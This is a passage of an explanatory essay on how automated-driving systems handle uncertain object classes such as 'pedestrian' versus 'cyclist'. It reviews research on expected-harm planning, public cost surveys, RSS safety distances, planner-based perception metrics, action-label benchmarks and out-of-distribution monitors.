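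In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2018) distinguish these sources of doubt. They define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider, and use "conceptual uncertainty" for the possibility that people interpret such a definition differently. Other sources include the scene, the sensors, the labels, the trained model and the difference between training conditions and real roads. They want engineers to measure several of these sources, but not conceptual uncertainty, while the vehicle is driving. Expert reviews and disagreement between annotators can reveal conceptual uncertainty during development.

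For a true borderline case, it is more useful to ask what harm each action risks:

expected harm(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) *h*(*a*, *o*), summed over everything *o* that might happen

where *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the car takes action *a*, and *h*(*a*, *o*) is the resulting harm. When the light turns green, the woman may ride off (say with probability 0.90), push her bicycle towards the kerb (0.07) or wobble and fall (0.03). If overtaking her at once would do harm of 0, 100 and 500 in these cases, its expected harm is 22. Waiting until she has moved might cost 2 whatever she does. The car should wait, and nobody has had to decide whether she is a pedestrian.

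The probabilities in this calculation are about facts, such as whether a person astride a bicycle will ride off. Recordings can show how often such people do, and the figure might be 90 percent even if most annotators called them pedestrians. A planner that predicts a person's movement from her class alone would get this wrong, so it should also use her posture and recent motion. Whether she counts as a pedestrian still matters where the law attaches a duty to the word, as at a marked crossing, but stopping there in either case usually adds only a few seconds.

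Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) address a similar question in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*. Their car can ask a large vision-language model on a remote server about an unclear object, but the answer takes time. Before asking, the system builds several plausible versions of the scene, runs the planner on each and estimates how much a clear answer would improve the plan. If every version leads to the same plan, asking would not improve it. In a driving simulator, this method halved the number of unnecessary requests compared with asking at fixed intervals, and raised the share of successful trips by more than 6 percent. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses a comparable check to decide whether a suspected perception failure requires a safety manoeuvre.

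Chen and colleagues designed their method for doubt about facts, which a better model can resolve. Asking a remote model about the woman on the bicycle would only add another classification. But the first half of the method still works for her. If "pedestrian" and "cyclist" lead to the same plan, the car can leave the class unsettled. If they lead to different plans, it can look for one that is acceptable under both labels.

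### Costs chosen by the public

Someone still has to decide how bad each outcome is. Chan and colleagues asked the public in an online survey between June 2019 and November 2020, collecting 5,045 answers from 520 people. Participants saw street photographs, each with one highlighted object, and rated how serious it would be if software mistook that object for something in each of five other groups. The scale ran from 1 to 1,000,000 times as bad as confusing a car and a bus. The survey randomly told each person to imagine being a passenger in the car or a road user outside it.

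Passengers assigned an average cost of about 55,000 to mistaking a human for driveable ground, and people outside assigned about 324,000. The average was about 447,000 among women and 40,000 among men. The answers as a whole differed significantly, in the statistical sense, both between the two perspectives and between women and men.

The researchers then applied each group's average costs to the output of a network that assigns a class to every pixel. They counted a person as overlooked if the software recognised less than half of the person's area in the image.

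| Source of the costs | Recall for human pixels | Precision for human pixels | People overlooked within 46.5 m | People overlooked within 20.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 94.6% | 85.0% | 534 | 77 |
| Road users outside | 93.7% | 86.2% | 607 | 82 |
| Women | 94.0% | 86.0% | 599 | 81 |
| Men | 94.2% | 85.6% | 550 | 79 |
| All mistakes cost the same | 91.8% | 88.2% | 745 | 90 |

The distances are the assumed braking distances at 50 and 30 kilometres per hour. The paper gives a total of 2,394 people within the longer distance, but its percentages imply about 3,940. Using any group's costs detected more people than using equal costs. Using the costs of all participants together lowered the average overlap between predicted and true areas, over all six groups of objects, from 90.0 percent to 81.6 percent.

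The people who rated missed humans as most serious did not end up with the most sensitive software, because they also gave higher penalties to mistaking other things for humans, and the two partly cancelled out. For example, if the penalty for mistaking something else for a human rises from 5 to 50, and the penalty for missing a human rises from 1,000 to 6,000, the threshold rises from 0.005 to 0.008. The software becomes less cautious although both penalties went up, which the participants almost certainly did not intend.

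Chan and colleagues suggest that the loss of precision, 3.2 percentage points with the passengers' costs, could be acceptable. That is hard to judge from pixel-level precision alone. The car has no new reason to brake if the extra "human" pixels surround real people, but it may brake for each human shape they form on an empty road. The example images show slightly larger outlines around people, which favours the first case, but the study did not count needless stops.

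The paper mentions engineers, companies, philosophers, standards bodies, politicians, judges and the public as possible decision-makers, and it neither recommends nor rejects using the survey's costs in cars. Participants on average found the survey "challenging", and some said they could not foresee the consequences of their answers. Following the majority's preferences may also harm a vulnerable minority. A European Commission expert group wants the wider public to take part in such decisions. A German ethics commission forbids offsetting one victim against another but accepts general programming that reduces injuries.

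The public seems well placed to judge how many needless stops are worth accepting to avoid one injury, but not to set 30 numbers whose effects depend on their ratios. Engineers could ask people about outcomes and work out the numbers from their answers. Chan and colleagues suggest showing participants the consequences of their choices. If engineers set the numbers by default, they still decide how to weigh these outcomes, but nobody is told that a decision was made.

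### The case against constant caution

A car that treats every doubtful object as a person can still injure people by braking hard. If two cars travel at 50 kilometres per hour and brake equally hard, the driver behind needs a gap of about 21 metres to avoid a collision if they take 1.5 seconds to react, and many drivers leave less. A car that stops for bags and shadows also blocks the road for buses and ambulances.

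Complaints about false braking have led to investigations. In February 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened one into about 416,000 Tesla cars, after 354 complaints in nine months about unexpected braking. The agency knew of no crashes or injuries then. In the same month it opened another into about 1.7 million Hondas, after 278 complaints, six of which alleged collisions with minor injuries. The previous autumn Tesla had recalled 11,704 cars because a software error could trigger false collision warnings or emergency braking.

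These figures are for driver assistance systems, not driverless cars. Complaints are unverified, and many drivers never complain, so the figures are a poor measure of how often cars brake unnecessarily. They also don't show that a low threshold caused the braking. The recall concerned a communication fault inside the car's computer, which no choice of threshold would have prevented.

Drivers who lose patience with false alarms can switch an emergency brake off. Suppose one version prevents 50 percent of collisions with pedestrians and a more sensitive version prevents 60 percent. If a quarter of drivers switch off the sensitive version and everyone keeps the other on, the sensitive version prevents only 45 percent. The developer of a driverless taxi can do much the same, as Uber did when it delayed emergency braking because of false alarms.

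### Slowing down before deciding

Much of this conflict comes from offering the car only two choices. Adding a third, slowing gently, changes the thresholds a good deal. Suppose these are the costs:

| Action | Cost if harmless | Cost if a person | Best when the probability of a person is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 1,000 | below 0.0005 |
| Slow gently | 0.5 | 20 | between 0.0005 and 0.18 |
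| Brake hard | 5 | 0 | above 0.18 |

Slowing does little harm even when the object is a person, because the car can still stop once it has a better view. The threshold for hard braking rises from 0.005 to 0.18, so the 300 objects with a probability of 0.01 would no longer cause any emergency stops. The car would still slow for each of them, which could make driving tedious. Gentle braking is also much safer for the traffic behind. If the car in front slows at 2 metres per second squared instead of 8, a following driver who has the same reaction time and then brakes hard needs a gap of only about 3 metres instead of 21.

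Slowing also helps with the woman on the bicycle, because it leaves more room for whatever she does next.

Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, tried a graded response on a real racing car. A network classified the track ahead as straight or as an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right. They measured its uncertainty by entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) log₂ *p*(*c*)

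which is 0 when one class is certain and 2.81 when all seven are equally likely. The car ran at full requested speed below 2.2, then at 90, 80 and 60 percent as the entropy rose, and cut the throttle at 2.6. On a normal course it slowed mainly at the more complex turns. Among fallen and randomly placed cones it stayed slow for long stretches and often nearly stopped.

The experiment shows that a car can adjust its speed this way in real time, but it involved no road users. Entropy would be a poor guide to speed around them because it measures how spread out the probabilities are, not the consequences of a mistake. An object that is a bin with probability 0.99 and a person with probability 0.01 has an entropy of only 0.08, and an even split between "pedestrian" and "cyclist" has an entropy of 1. Both values are below the first step in the racing car's rule, so the car would not adjust its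 speed in either case.

A car can also give a doubtful object more room. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compares two programs of nearly the same design that predict where other road users will go. One also receives the probability of each class. The planner draws an ellipse that contains the other vehicle's predicted centre with a chosen probability, enlarges it to allow for the size of both vehicles, and keeps the car outside it. If that probability is 95 percent and the uncertainty σ is the same in every direction, the ellipse starts as a circle with a radius of 2.45σ. When σ rises from 0.3 to 0.6 metres, the car leaves about 0.7 metres more room.

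On a dataset with class probabilities, the program that used them predicted positions over three seconds with an average error of 0.63 metres, compared with 0.72 metres for the program that didn't (counting the best of five predictions each time). Shah and colleagues also report that the program using class probabilities led to better driving in complex simulated scenarios. But the data for the driving tests had no class probabilities, so it is unclear how much of that improvement came from using them.

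### Safety distances that allow for doubt

A formal rule can also limit what the planner may do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics. The aim is that no accidents happen if everyone follows the rules. One of them sets a minimum distance to the vehicle in front. Leaving out any acceleration during the reaction time, it is

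*d* = *v*ρ + *v*² / 2*b* − *v*′² / 2*b*′

where *v* is the car's speed, ρ its reaction time and *b* its braking deceleration, and *v*′ and *b*′ are the speed and hardest braking of the vehicle in front. The formula takes these values as correct. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *PURSS*, extended RSS to perception that may be wrong.

In slides that explain the method, Czarnecki, in *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, replaces each uncertain item with a broader one. A class becomes a superclass and a measured number becomes an interval. The result covers a set *S* of possible situations, and an action counts as safe only if it is safe in all of them:

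Safe(*S*) = ∩ Safe(*s*), over every situation *s* in *S*

For a car at 50 kilometres per hour with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, *b* = 6 and *b*′ = 8 metres per second squared, this gives:

| What the car knows about the object ahead | Distance to keep |
|---|---|
| A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h | 11 m |
| A vehicle travelling at 36 to 50 km/h | 17 m |
| Something in the lane, standing still or moving forwards | 23 m |

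Less knowledge leads to a larger distance, the reverse of what Uber's software did with "other" objects. The method's inventors designed it for mistaken perception, but it also suits the case of the woman at the red light. The set contains both "pedestrian" and "cyclist", so the car takes only actions that are safe for both. Unlike the cost rule, the method doesn't need a probability for either word.

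It also lets the developer demand the most certainty where an error would be worst. In Czarnecki's example, the system must be able to tell whether anything obstructs the lane at all times within its operational design domain, at a level of 10⁻⁹, which is apparently the permitted chance of error. It must distinguish a moving vehicle from a static object only 90 percent of the time, at a level of 10⁻⁴. When it cannot make that distinction, it treats the object as a lane obstruction of unknown kind. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the confidence that the true situation lies in the set is a lower bound on the probability that the chosen action is safe.

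Czarnecki admitted that nobody could show that machine learning reaches the levels collision avoidance needs, and saw its use in anticipating risks further ahead. The slides predate the paper's publication in 2020, but 10⁻⁹ is still very demanding. A tester would need about three billion independent cases without an error, by the same reasoning that gave 600 objects for 0.5 percent.

Wide sets also make a car overly cautious. Czarnecki notes that RSS is already more cautious than human drivers, for instance when merging, and *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) reports that it is hard to allow for uncertainty in RSS while leaving the car acceptable freedom to drive. In *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022) relax the requirement by limiting the probability that the car needs more distance than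 it keeps. If the object ahead is a moving vehicle with probability 0.99 and a stationary one with probability 0.01, a limit of 5 percent permits 11 metres, while a limit of 0.1 percent requires 23. This makes the car more usable, but the developer again has to choose a threshold and trust a small probability.

The rules also do not remove the need to weigh harms. Suppose an object ahead may be a carrier bag or a fallen motorcyclist, and a lorry is following 10 metres behind. Under RSS the car may brake hard, because keeping a safe distance is the lorry driver's responsibility. If the object is a bag and the lorry hits the car, the car's passengers may be hurt even though the car followed the rules.

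## Judging perception by its effect on driving

If a detector mistakes a carrier bag for a fallen motorcyclist, the car may brake hard with a lorry behind it when the bag is in its lane, but it will drive past as usual when the bag is in a ditch. Ordinary detection scores count the two mistakes equally. Some researchers propose instead counting each error according to how much it changes what the vehicle does.

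A developer could define classes the same way. Two objects would belong to one class if the car ought to treat them alike, whatever people call them.

### Comparing two plans

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, turned this idea into a score for detectors, which they call PKL. Calculating it takes four steps:

1. Train a neural network as a planner. Theirs learned from about 1.2 million recorded paths of cars in nuScenes, a dataset of street scenes from Boston and Singapore. It divides the area around the car into squares 30 centimetres wide. For each quarter-second of roughly the next four seconds, it estimates how likely the car is to be in each square.
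2. Give the planner the true objects, meaning the boxes that annotators drew, and call the resulting probabilities *P*.
3. Give it the detector's boxes for the same scene, and call the resulting probabilities *Q*.
4. Measure how far *Q* departs from *P* at each future moment, and add up the results.

The measure in the last step is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log( *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*) ), summed over all positions *x*

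which is 0 when *P* and *Q* are identical and grows when *Q* is small at positions where *P* is large. The score is then

PKL = Σ *D*(*P*ₜ ‖ *Q*ₜ), summed over the future moments *t*

so a perfect detector scores 0 and higher scores are worse.

Here is an invented example with a single future moment and only two positions, stopped before a crossing and on the crossing. With a pedestrian on the crossing, the planner gives these positions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the detector misses her, they become 0.2 and 0.8. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is

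0.9 log(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 log(0.1 / 0.8) = 1.354 − 0.208 = 1.146

The table compares this with two other mistakes.

| Mistake | *P* (stopped, on crossing) | *Q* (stopped, on crossing) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the pedestrian on the crossing | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 1.15 |
| Finds her but misses a bin on the pavement | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Reports a pedestrian on an empty crossing | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.36 |

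Missing the bin barely affects the score, as intended. But the needless stop scores worse than driving at the pedestrian, because KL divergence measures how much the plan changes, regardless of who gets hurt. A developer who wants missed people to count for more still has to weight the errors herself, as she does when choosing a detection threshold.

### What people found more dangerous

Philion and colleagues compared PKL with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines average precision with errors in the position, size and heading of boxes. When they deleted vehicles from the true scene, PKL worsened most if the vehicles were close or fast, while NDS stayed about the same. For one leading detector, the scene with the worst PKL contained a false box right in front of the car, which made the truck ahead seem to be reversing.

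They then asked online workers which of two sets of detection errors in the same scene was more dangerous. To make people care about the car, they named it Herbie. Of 730 responses about 75 scenes, 79 percent agreed with PKL and 21 percent with NDS.

This is decent evidence that PKL is closer to people's sense of danger, but Philion and colleagues chose scenes on which the two scores disagreed, so the result doesn't show how often switching from one to the other would matter. They also doubt that every worker understood the task. Some commented, for example, that Herbie "runs into an object", which suggests that they mistook detection errors for collisions. And the workers were judging short animations of boxes, which may be a poor guide to what causes injuries.

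### Faults inherited from the planner

If a planner ignores an object, *P* and *Q* are the same whether or not the detector finds it, so the score does not penalize a miss. If Uber had scored its detector with the planner from the Tempe crash, which ignored "other" objects outside the car's path, the score would not have penalized the detector for failing to report such an object at the roadside, and would have hidden the combination of faults that most needed attention.

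The planner that Philion and colleagues trained takes as input three map layers and the outlines of detected objects at five moments, apparently without the objects' classes. If so, a detector that called every pedestrian a cyclist but drew every box correctly would get a perfect score of 0. The same mislabeling could be disastrous with a planner that uses class to predict how objects move.

The ground-truth objects also depend on a class list. If annotators have no class for a walking delivery robot and leave it out, a detector that correctly reports the robot would get a worse score, because the plan based on its output avoids an object that isn't in the annotations.

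Results for one planner may not hold for another. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave two planners the true objects and counted an event as a success if the car had no at-fault collision, stayed on the road, broke no rules and did not stall. One planner succeeded in 89.7 percent of events and the other in 56.8 percent, so many of the second planner's failures had nothing to do with detection. An adaptation method that improved detection made the first planner succeed more often with all three detectors tested, but helped the second with only two of them. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes another planner-based score, acknowledges that such scores are comparable only under the same planner and recommends that developers verify the planner first.

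The results also depend on whether the detection errors are real or simulated. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) ran two published planners on detections from a low-compute detector and a better one in 1,440 recorded situations. The better detector's recall was higher by 0.12, but a simulation of the detectors' errors, fitted to another dataset, predicted a gap of 0.34. With the simulated errors, the choice of detector also seemed to affect driving more often than it did with real detections.

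### Weighting errors by a driver's priorities

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, object that a bad PKL could result from a weak planner, since a better one might have produced a good plan from the same detections. They replace the planner with a cost function, which scores how undesirable a situation is without choosing a path. Their function sums six terms, including distance from the lane's centre, steering and braking effort, and closeness to other road users. They estimated the weight of each term from human driving in 128 nuScenes scenes.

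The gradient of this cost with respect to another road user's position shows how sharply the cost changes if that position changes slightly. Ivanovic and Pavone use its size, *g*, to weight ordinary errors:

weighted error = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*g*ₐ) × error(*a*), summed over the *n* road users *a*

where *f* is a function that increases with *g*. In a simulated head-on encounter, they compared two predictions of another vehicle's path with equal position errors. The one that veered into the car's path had a gradient of 0.90, and the one that veered away had 0.21. Their weighting adds any excess over the gradient of the true path, 0.57, to a base weight of 1. The dangerous error therefore gets a weight of 1.33 and the other stays at 1. (They report the difference as 25 percent, but the formula gives a third.)

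For detectors, the metric divides the position error allowed for a correct box by 1 + *g*. If the allowed error is normally 2 metres and *g* is 3, the detector has to place the object within half a metre of its true position. A leading detector scored lower under this rule, which means some of its errors concerned road users that mattered to the car's plan.

This method works with any planner, but it still relies on a model of what a driver cares about. As printed, the closeness terms depend only on the nearest road user, either now or in the predicted future. A pedestrian slightly further away than a parked car could therefore get no extra weight at that moment. The terms also do not distinguish between a person and a parked car at the same distance.

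### Zones from possible motion

Another way to judge perception without a planner is to ask which collisions are physically possible. In *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to vehicles that a detector reports where none exists, to find which of them could make the car brake harder than 3.5 metres per second squared after a half-second reaction time.

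Topan and colleagues start from every arrangement in which the two vehicles touch and calculate backwards, using Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. This produces a zone of positions, headings and speeds from which some combination of steering and acceleration leads to a collision before the car has stopped. A computer then looks up whether each false detection lies inside the zone. They require the zone to contain every object that could cause a collision, and accept that it will also contain some that could not.

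On nuScenes, one detector produced 4,644 false vehicles, of which only 35 were in the safety zone. A circle based on the car's stopping distance contained 305 but missed 13 of those 35, because it doesn't account for how the other vehicle is moving. These figures suggest that most false detections would do little harm. They depend on the planner reacting within half a second and then being able to brake at the stated rate. A later paper from the same project, *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition*, says the zones are typically larger than necessary and shrinks them by considering manoeuvres separately.

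Classes matter again here because the calculation depends on how an object can move. Topan and colleagues say the motion model depends on whether the object is a vehicle, a pedestrian or a cyclist, and they tested only vehicles. For someone astride a bicycle, the developer could combine the zones for pedestrians and cyclists, but would still have to recognise that those are the two possibilities.

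### The same mistake at 50 and 10 metres

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express errors as the braking or steering they would require. If the object ahead keeps a constant speed, the deceleration the car needs is

*a* = *v*² / ( 2(*R* − *v*ρ) )

where *v* is the speed at which the car is closing in, *R* the distance and ρ the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. For an object that the detector misses, they take the highest value of *a* while it stays undetected. For a false detection, they multiply the average by how long the error lasts, which gives the speed the car would lose for nothing.

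Suppose a car is travelling at 36 kilometres per hour towards a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The detector labels her "cyclist", so the planner expects her to ride away along the lane. Because she is in fact crossing, the car closes in at its full speed. If the detector corrects the label when she is 50 metres ahead, the formula gives a required braking of 1.1 metres per second squared, which passengers would barely notice. At 20 metres the figure is 2.9, and at 10 metres it is 7.1, which Kaul and colleagues would put in their most severe group. The harm from the same wrong label therefore depends on how far away she is when the detector corrects it, and at 10 metres the error may kill her.

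But the error at 50 metres is harmless only if something corrects it in time. Scoring each image separately would show a long series of harmless errors followed by a serious one. In Tempe, the first misclassification came while there was still plenty of time to brake. Scoring the whole encounter by its worst moment, as Kaul and colleagues do for missed objects, avoids this problem.

One study tested three detectors on cars and trucks in two datasets and found that 65 to 93 percent of errors fell below its thresholds for serious errors. Judging the detectors by their effect on driving also changed their ranking. One detector produced fewer false detections of cars than another (36,239 against 40,172) but would have caused about 50 percent more needless loss of speed, because its false detections lasted longer.

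The number of serious errors depends heavily on the method used to check for a possible collision. Kaul and colleagues' main check allows for a wide range of movements but ignores lanes. By that check, the three detectors together missed 2,946 vehicles in nuScenes in a way that would have required hard braking. A stricter check, which follows a single predicted path for each vehicle, reduced the count to 47. For cars, about 90 percent of the misses that the main check flagged as serious were outside the path of the test car, typically more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend the method for finding errors worth examining, and say it cannot replace tests in which the car reacts to what it perceives.

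A dangerous scene can also make a trivial error look dangerous. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a vehicle that cuts in front of the car while the software misjudges the speed of a distant cyclist. The software perceived the vehicle correctly, so the risk from that vehicle should not count against perception.

*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe from unsafe errors more simply. A detection counts as a miss if it places an object's nearest surface too far away by more than a set margin, which is more dangerous than placing it too close.

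### Whether purpose settles new cases

All these methods measure how much an error matters once somebody has decided what the car should have done. For familiar objects, that decision is often easier than choosing a class, so a developer who uses a purposive definition need not settle whether a wheelchair user is a "pedestrian" or a "rider".

Judging perception by its purpose also helps with new objects. However many devices manufacturers invent for people to ride on, a car can still respond only by changing its speed and direction.

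The right response may still be undecided. Suppose a walking delivery robot stumbles into the road in front of a car that has a van close behind it. Braking hard would save the robot but might injure the people in both vehicles. The aim of avoiding harm to people favours gentle braking, while the aim of avoiding collisions favours an emergency stop. These aims seldom conflict over pedestrians, so the developer may never have chosen between them. Fuller's appeal to purpose had the same problem. "Harm" also has borderline cases, such as frightening someone by passing close at speed.

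So purpose reduces, but does not eliminate, the cases the developer has to decide. A study of action labels gives some idea of what is left.

### Labels for acceptable actions

The 2026 benchmark *CoLT-Drive* labels images by what a car may do next instead of by what an object is. It uses images made by inserting 50 kinds of object into 29 street scenes with an image editor. An action pairs one of five speeds (keep speed, slow down, yield, creep or stop) with one of five directions (keep lane, nudge left, nudge right, change lane left or change lane right), giving 25 possible pairs. Each image has a set of acceptable pairs. For example, if a dog is on the left of the lane, the car should nudge to the right.

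Some objects that look alike require different actions. A car should slow down and steer around a pothole, but it may drive over a dark stain at full speed. Other objects have different names but require similar actions, so pedestrians, cyclists, wheelchair users, scooter riders and dogs all belong to one group of living things.

Before conferring, the benchmark's three reviewers gave different lists for 380 of 1,768 images, or 21.5 percent:

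| Group | Examples | Images on which the lists differed |
|---|---|---|
| Road hazards | Pothole, oil spill, open manhole | 35.6% |
| Living things | Pedestrian, wheelchair user, dog | 20.7% |
| Other loose objects | Traffic cone, shopping cart | 18.7% |
| Full blockages | Fallen tree, overturned forklift | 16.6% |
| Harmless things | Shadow, plastic bag | 16.3% |

The reviewers often disagreed about how strongly the car should respond, whether it should stay in its lane or steer around the object, which side was safe, and whether to slow for something it could drive over. For road hazards, they were divided between continuing carefully in the lane, steering around the hazard, and stopping.

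The count is strict, since one extra pair on one reviewer's list made the lists differ. Many of these disagreements would matter little on the road, because a car that slows and one that yields may do almost the same thing. Some were probably about facts, such as how deep a pothole was. But competent people who no longer had to choose a class still disagreed about one image in five. The borderline cases were now about questions such as whether an object deserved slowing down for, rather than whether it was a pedestrian.

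The process also relied on named categories before human review, when a template proposed actions for each image based on the object's type and position. Someone had to decide in advance what actions "dog" and "pothole" called for. If the reviewers saw these proposals, they may have agreed more than they would have unaided.

### Driving models that need no class list

An end-to-end driving model takes in sensor data and produces the car's motion directly. Engineers can train one on recordings of human drivers without giving it a list of object classes. The drivers slowed for pedestrians and ignored plastic bags, so the model might learn the right distinctions from what they did.

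A model trained on ordinary driving may learn too little about unusual objects. *CoLT-Drive* further trained a small vision-language model on about 200,000 samples of ordinary driving. The model's accuracy in choosing actions rose from 12.4 to 58.3 percent on ordinary scenes but fell from 50.3 to 32.4 percent on scenes with inserted objects. Another training method, designed to preserve the model's general knowledge, reached 52.8 percent on ordinary scenes and 60.8 percent on scenes with inserted objects, so the loss is avoidable. The tests used still images and a choice of broad actions, and the paper warns against reading the results as evidence of safety on the road.

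Developers still use classes when they evaluate end-to-end models. *DriveMamba* (2026) presents such a model and reports both its average precision in detecting objects and the accuracy of its planned path. The paper also counts collisions by checking whether the car's box overlaps an obstacle's box, so annotators must first have decided which things to box. For example, driving over a carrier bag counts as a collision if annotators gave the bag a box.

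To test whether the model endangers wheelchair users, a tester has to find some, and she needs a definition of who counts as one. If the model reports no objects, she cannot measure recall. She could instead stage encounters, or insert a wheelchair user into recorded images, and check whether the planned path leaves enough room. The minimum number of encounters for each kind of person would stay the same, because it depends on the permitted failure rate, not on how the software works.

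After a crash, investigators have to use words such as "pedestrian" to describe who was hit. In Tempe they could also examine how the software's classification of the victim had changed. An end-to-end model might have left no such record, which would have made it harder to find out why the car failed to brake.

The law also uses vague categories such as "pedestrian". At a marked crossing in Germany, a driver's duty to wait depends on whether someone is pushing a bicycle or riding it. If an end-to-end model doesn't wait for a woman scooting across with one foot on a pedal, a court may have to decide whether she was a pedestrian, even though the model's developers never specified that category.

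## Revising the definition when an unforeseen case appears

Nobody can list in advance every object a vehicle will meet, and if Waismann was right, even a complete list would leave some of them unclassified. Part of the work of defining a class therefore happens after release. Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis has been running for a year when a courier firm in the same city starts delivering parcels by walking robot. The developer's definition of "pedestrian" leaves the robot open, so she has to do several things, roughly in this order:

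1. Notice that the object fits no class well, preferably before a car hits one.
2. Respond safely at once. On the road, the car slows or leaves more room. The developer may also keep the fleet away from streets where the robots walk.
3. Decide how to class the robot, and write down why.
4. Change the requirement, the labelling instructions, the existing labels and the tests.
5. Check that earlier decisions about other objects still hold.

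A broad fallback class helps with the second step because the car can act on it before anyone has made the decision. The fourth step is easy to leave half done. If annotators labelled robots "pedestrian" last year and label them "robot" this year, the model trains on both labels. Practitioners have reported such inconsistency after labelling instructions changed mid-project.

### Input unlike the training data

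A detector's confidence score does not reliably flag unforeseen cases, because the detector can assign a high score to a kind of object it has never seen. Engineers can add a second program, called a monitor, that estimates how much an input differs from the training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection.

One common design is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. Engineers train it on familiar images only, so that it rebuilds those well and, with luck, rebuilds anything else badly. If an image has *n* pixel values *x*ᵢ and the network rebuilds them as *y*ᵢ, its error is

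*r* = (1/*n*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

and the monitor flags the image when *r* exceeds a threshold. If engineers choose a threshold that 98 percent of ordinary pedestrian images stay below, the monitor will flag about 2 percent of ordinary pedestrians by design. It can also miss strange objects, since a network of this kind may rebuild a plain surface well even if it has never seen one.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. A radar tracks objects ahead. When an object is less than 4 seconds from a collision, a camera component determines whether it is a pedestrian, and if so, the car brakes at full power. The component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios and must also "reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data". To meet the second requirement,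 Borg and colleagues included an out-of-distribution monitor, which they call a safety cage.

The monitor rejects such input because braking for a traffic cone can also kill someone. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but also as one the driver can control by braking. A driver has almost no chance to counteract sudden, needless braking. This argument doesn't apply to a driverless taxi, which has no driver to brake for a pedestrian that the monitor has rejected. SMIRK's design also assumes that the car has other systems, such as one that detects large animals, so the car can still detect a moose that SMIRK rejects.

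Borg and colleagues report that generating training data in a simulator particularly limits the validity of the negative examples, which are images of things other than pedestrians. A real street contains far more such things than anyone is likely to model, so success in the simulator would be weak evidence that a monitor works outdoors. They also found that even a very restricted operational design domain led to a large safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Their safety case rests on 34 documents and other items, and a developer who changes the definition of "pedestrian" would have to review many of them.

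### When the filter rejects a pedestrian

SMIRK's second requirement concerns false positives, but a monitor of this kind can measure only resemblance:

| | Resembles the training data | Does not resemble it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Adult walking | Wheelchair user, man lying in the road |
| Not a person | Mannequin | Traffic cone, deer |

The developer wants to reject the bottom row, and the monitor rejects the right-hand column. The monitor is useful because both include the cones and the deer, but the right-hand column also includes the people a detector is already most likely to miss.

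Suppose a detector finds 95 percent of wheelchair users and 95 percent of other pedestrians, and the filter rejects 40 percent of the wheelchair users it found and 2 percent of the others. The combined system finds 57 percent of wheelchair users and 93.1 percent of other pedestrians. If one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, the overall miss rate is 6.9 percent, which is within the 7 percent that SMIRK's requirements allow at distances up to 50 metres. These figures are invented, but they show that a filter could make the system miss many wheelchair users without breaking the overall requirement. Testers should therefore run the tests for each kind of person on the detector and filter together.

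A safer design would make the car drive more cautiously when the monitor gives a warning. In SMIRK, the radar still reports an object on a collision course after the camera component has rejected it, so the car could slow gently while it gets a better view.

The left-hand column is a problem for the first step of the procedure. A walking robot with human proportions may resemble the training images so closely that the monitor does not flag it. The developer is more likely to learn of it from a remote operator, an engineer who reviews recordings, or a news report about the courier firm.

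### Monitoring conditions instead of objects

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, describe a monitor that watches the conditions in which a perception component works. It learns from records of when the component was right and when it was wrong, and groups similar conditions around a prototype. One prototype consists of clear weather, a city street, daytime and an image contrast of 0.67. Conditions at a distance *d* from the prototype belong to its group to the degree

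μ = 1 / (1 + *d*²/σ²)

where σ describes how widely the group spreads. The degree is 1 at the prototype, 0.5 at a distance of σ and 0.2 at twice that distance. Each group has a rule that predicts whether the component will make a mistake, and engineers can read the rules, which they cannot do with a neural network's internal numbers.

The groups also provide evidence for a safety case. If the component was wrong in 6 of the 200 recorded cases in a group, its error rate is 3 percent. Salvi and colleagues add a margin for sampling error, here about 2.4 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, so a developer would plan for an error rate of up to 5.4 percent.

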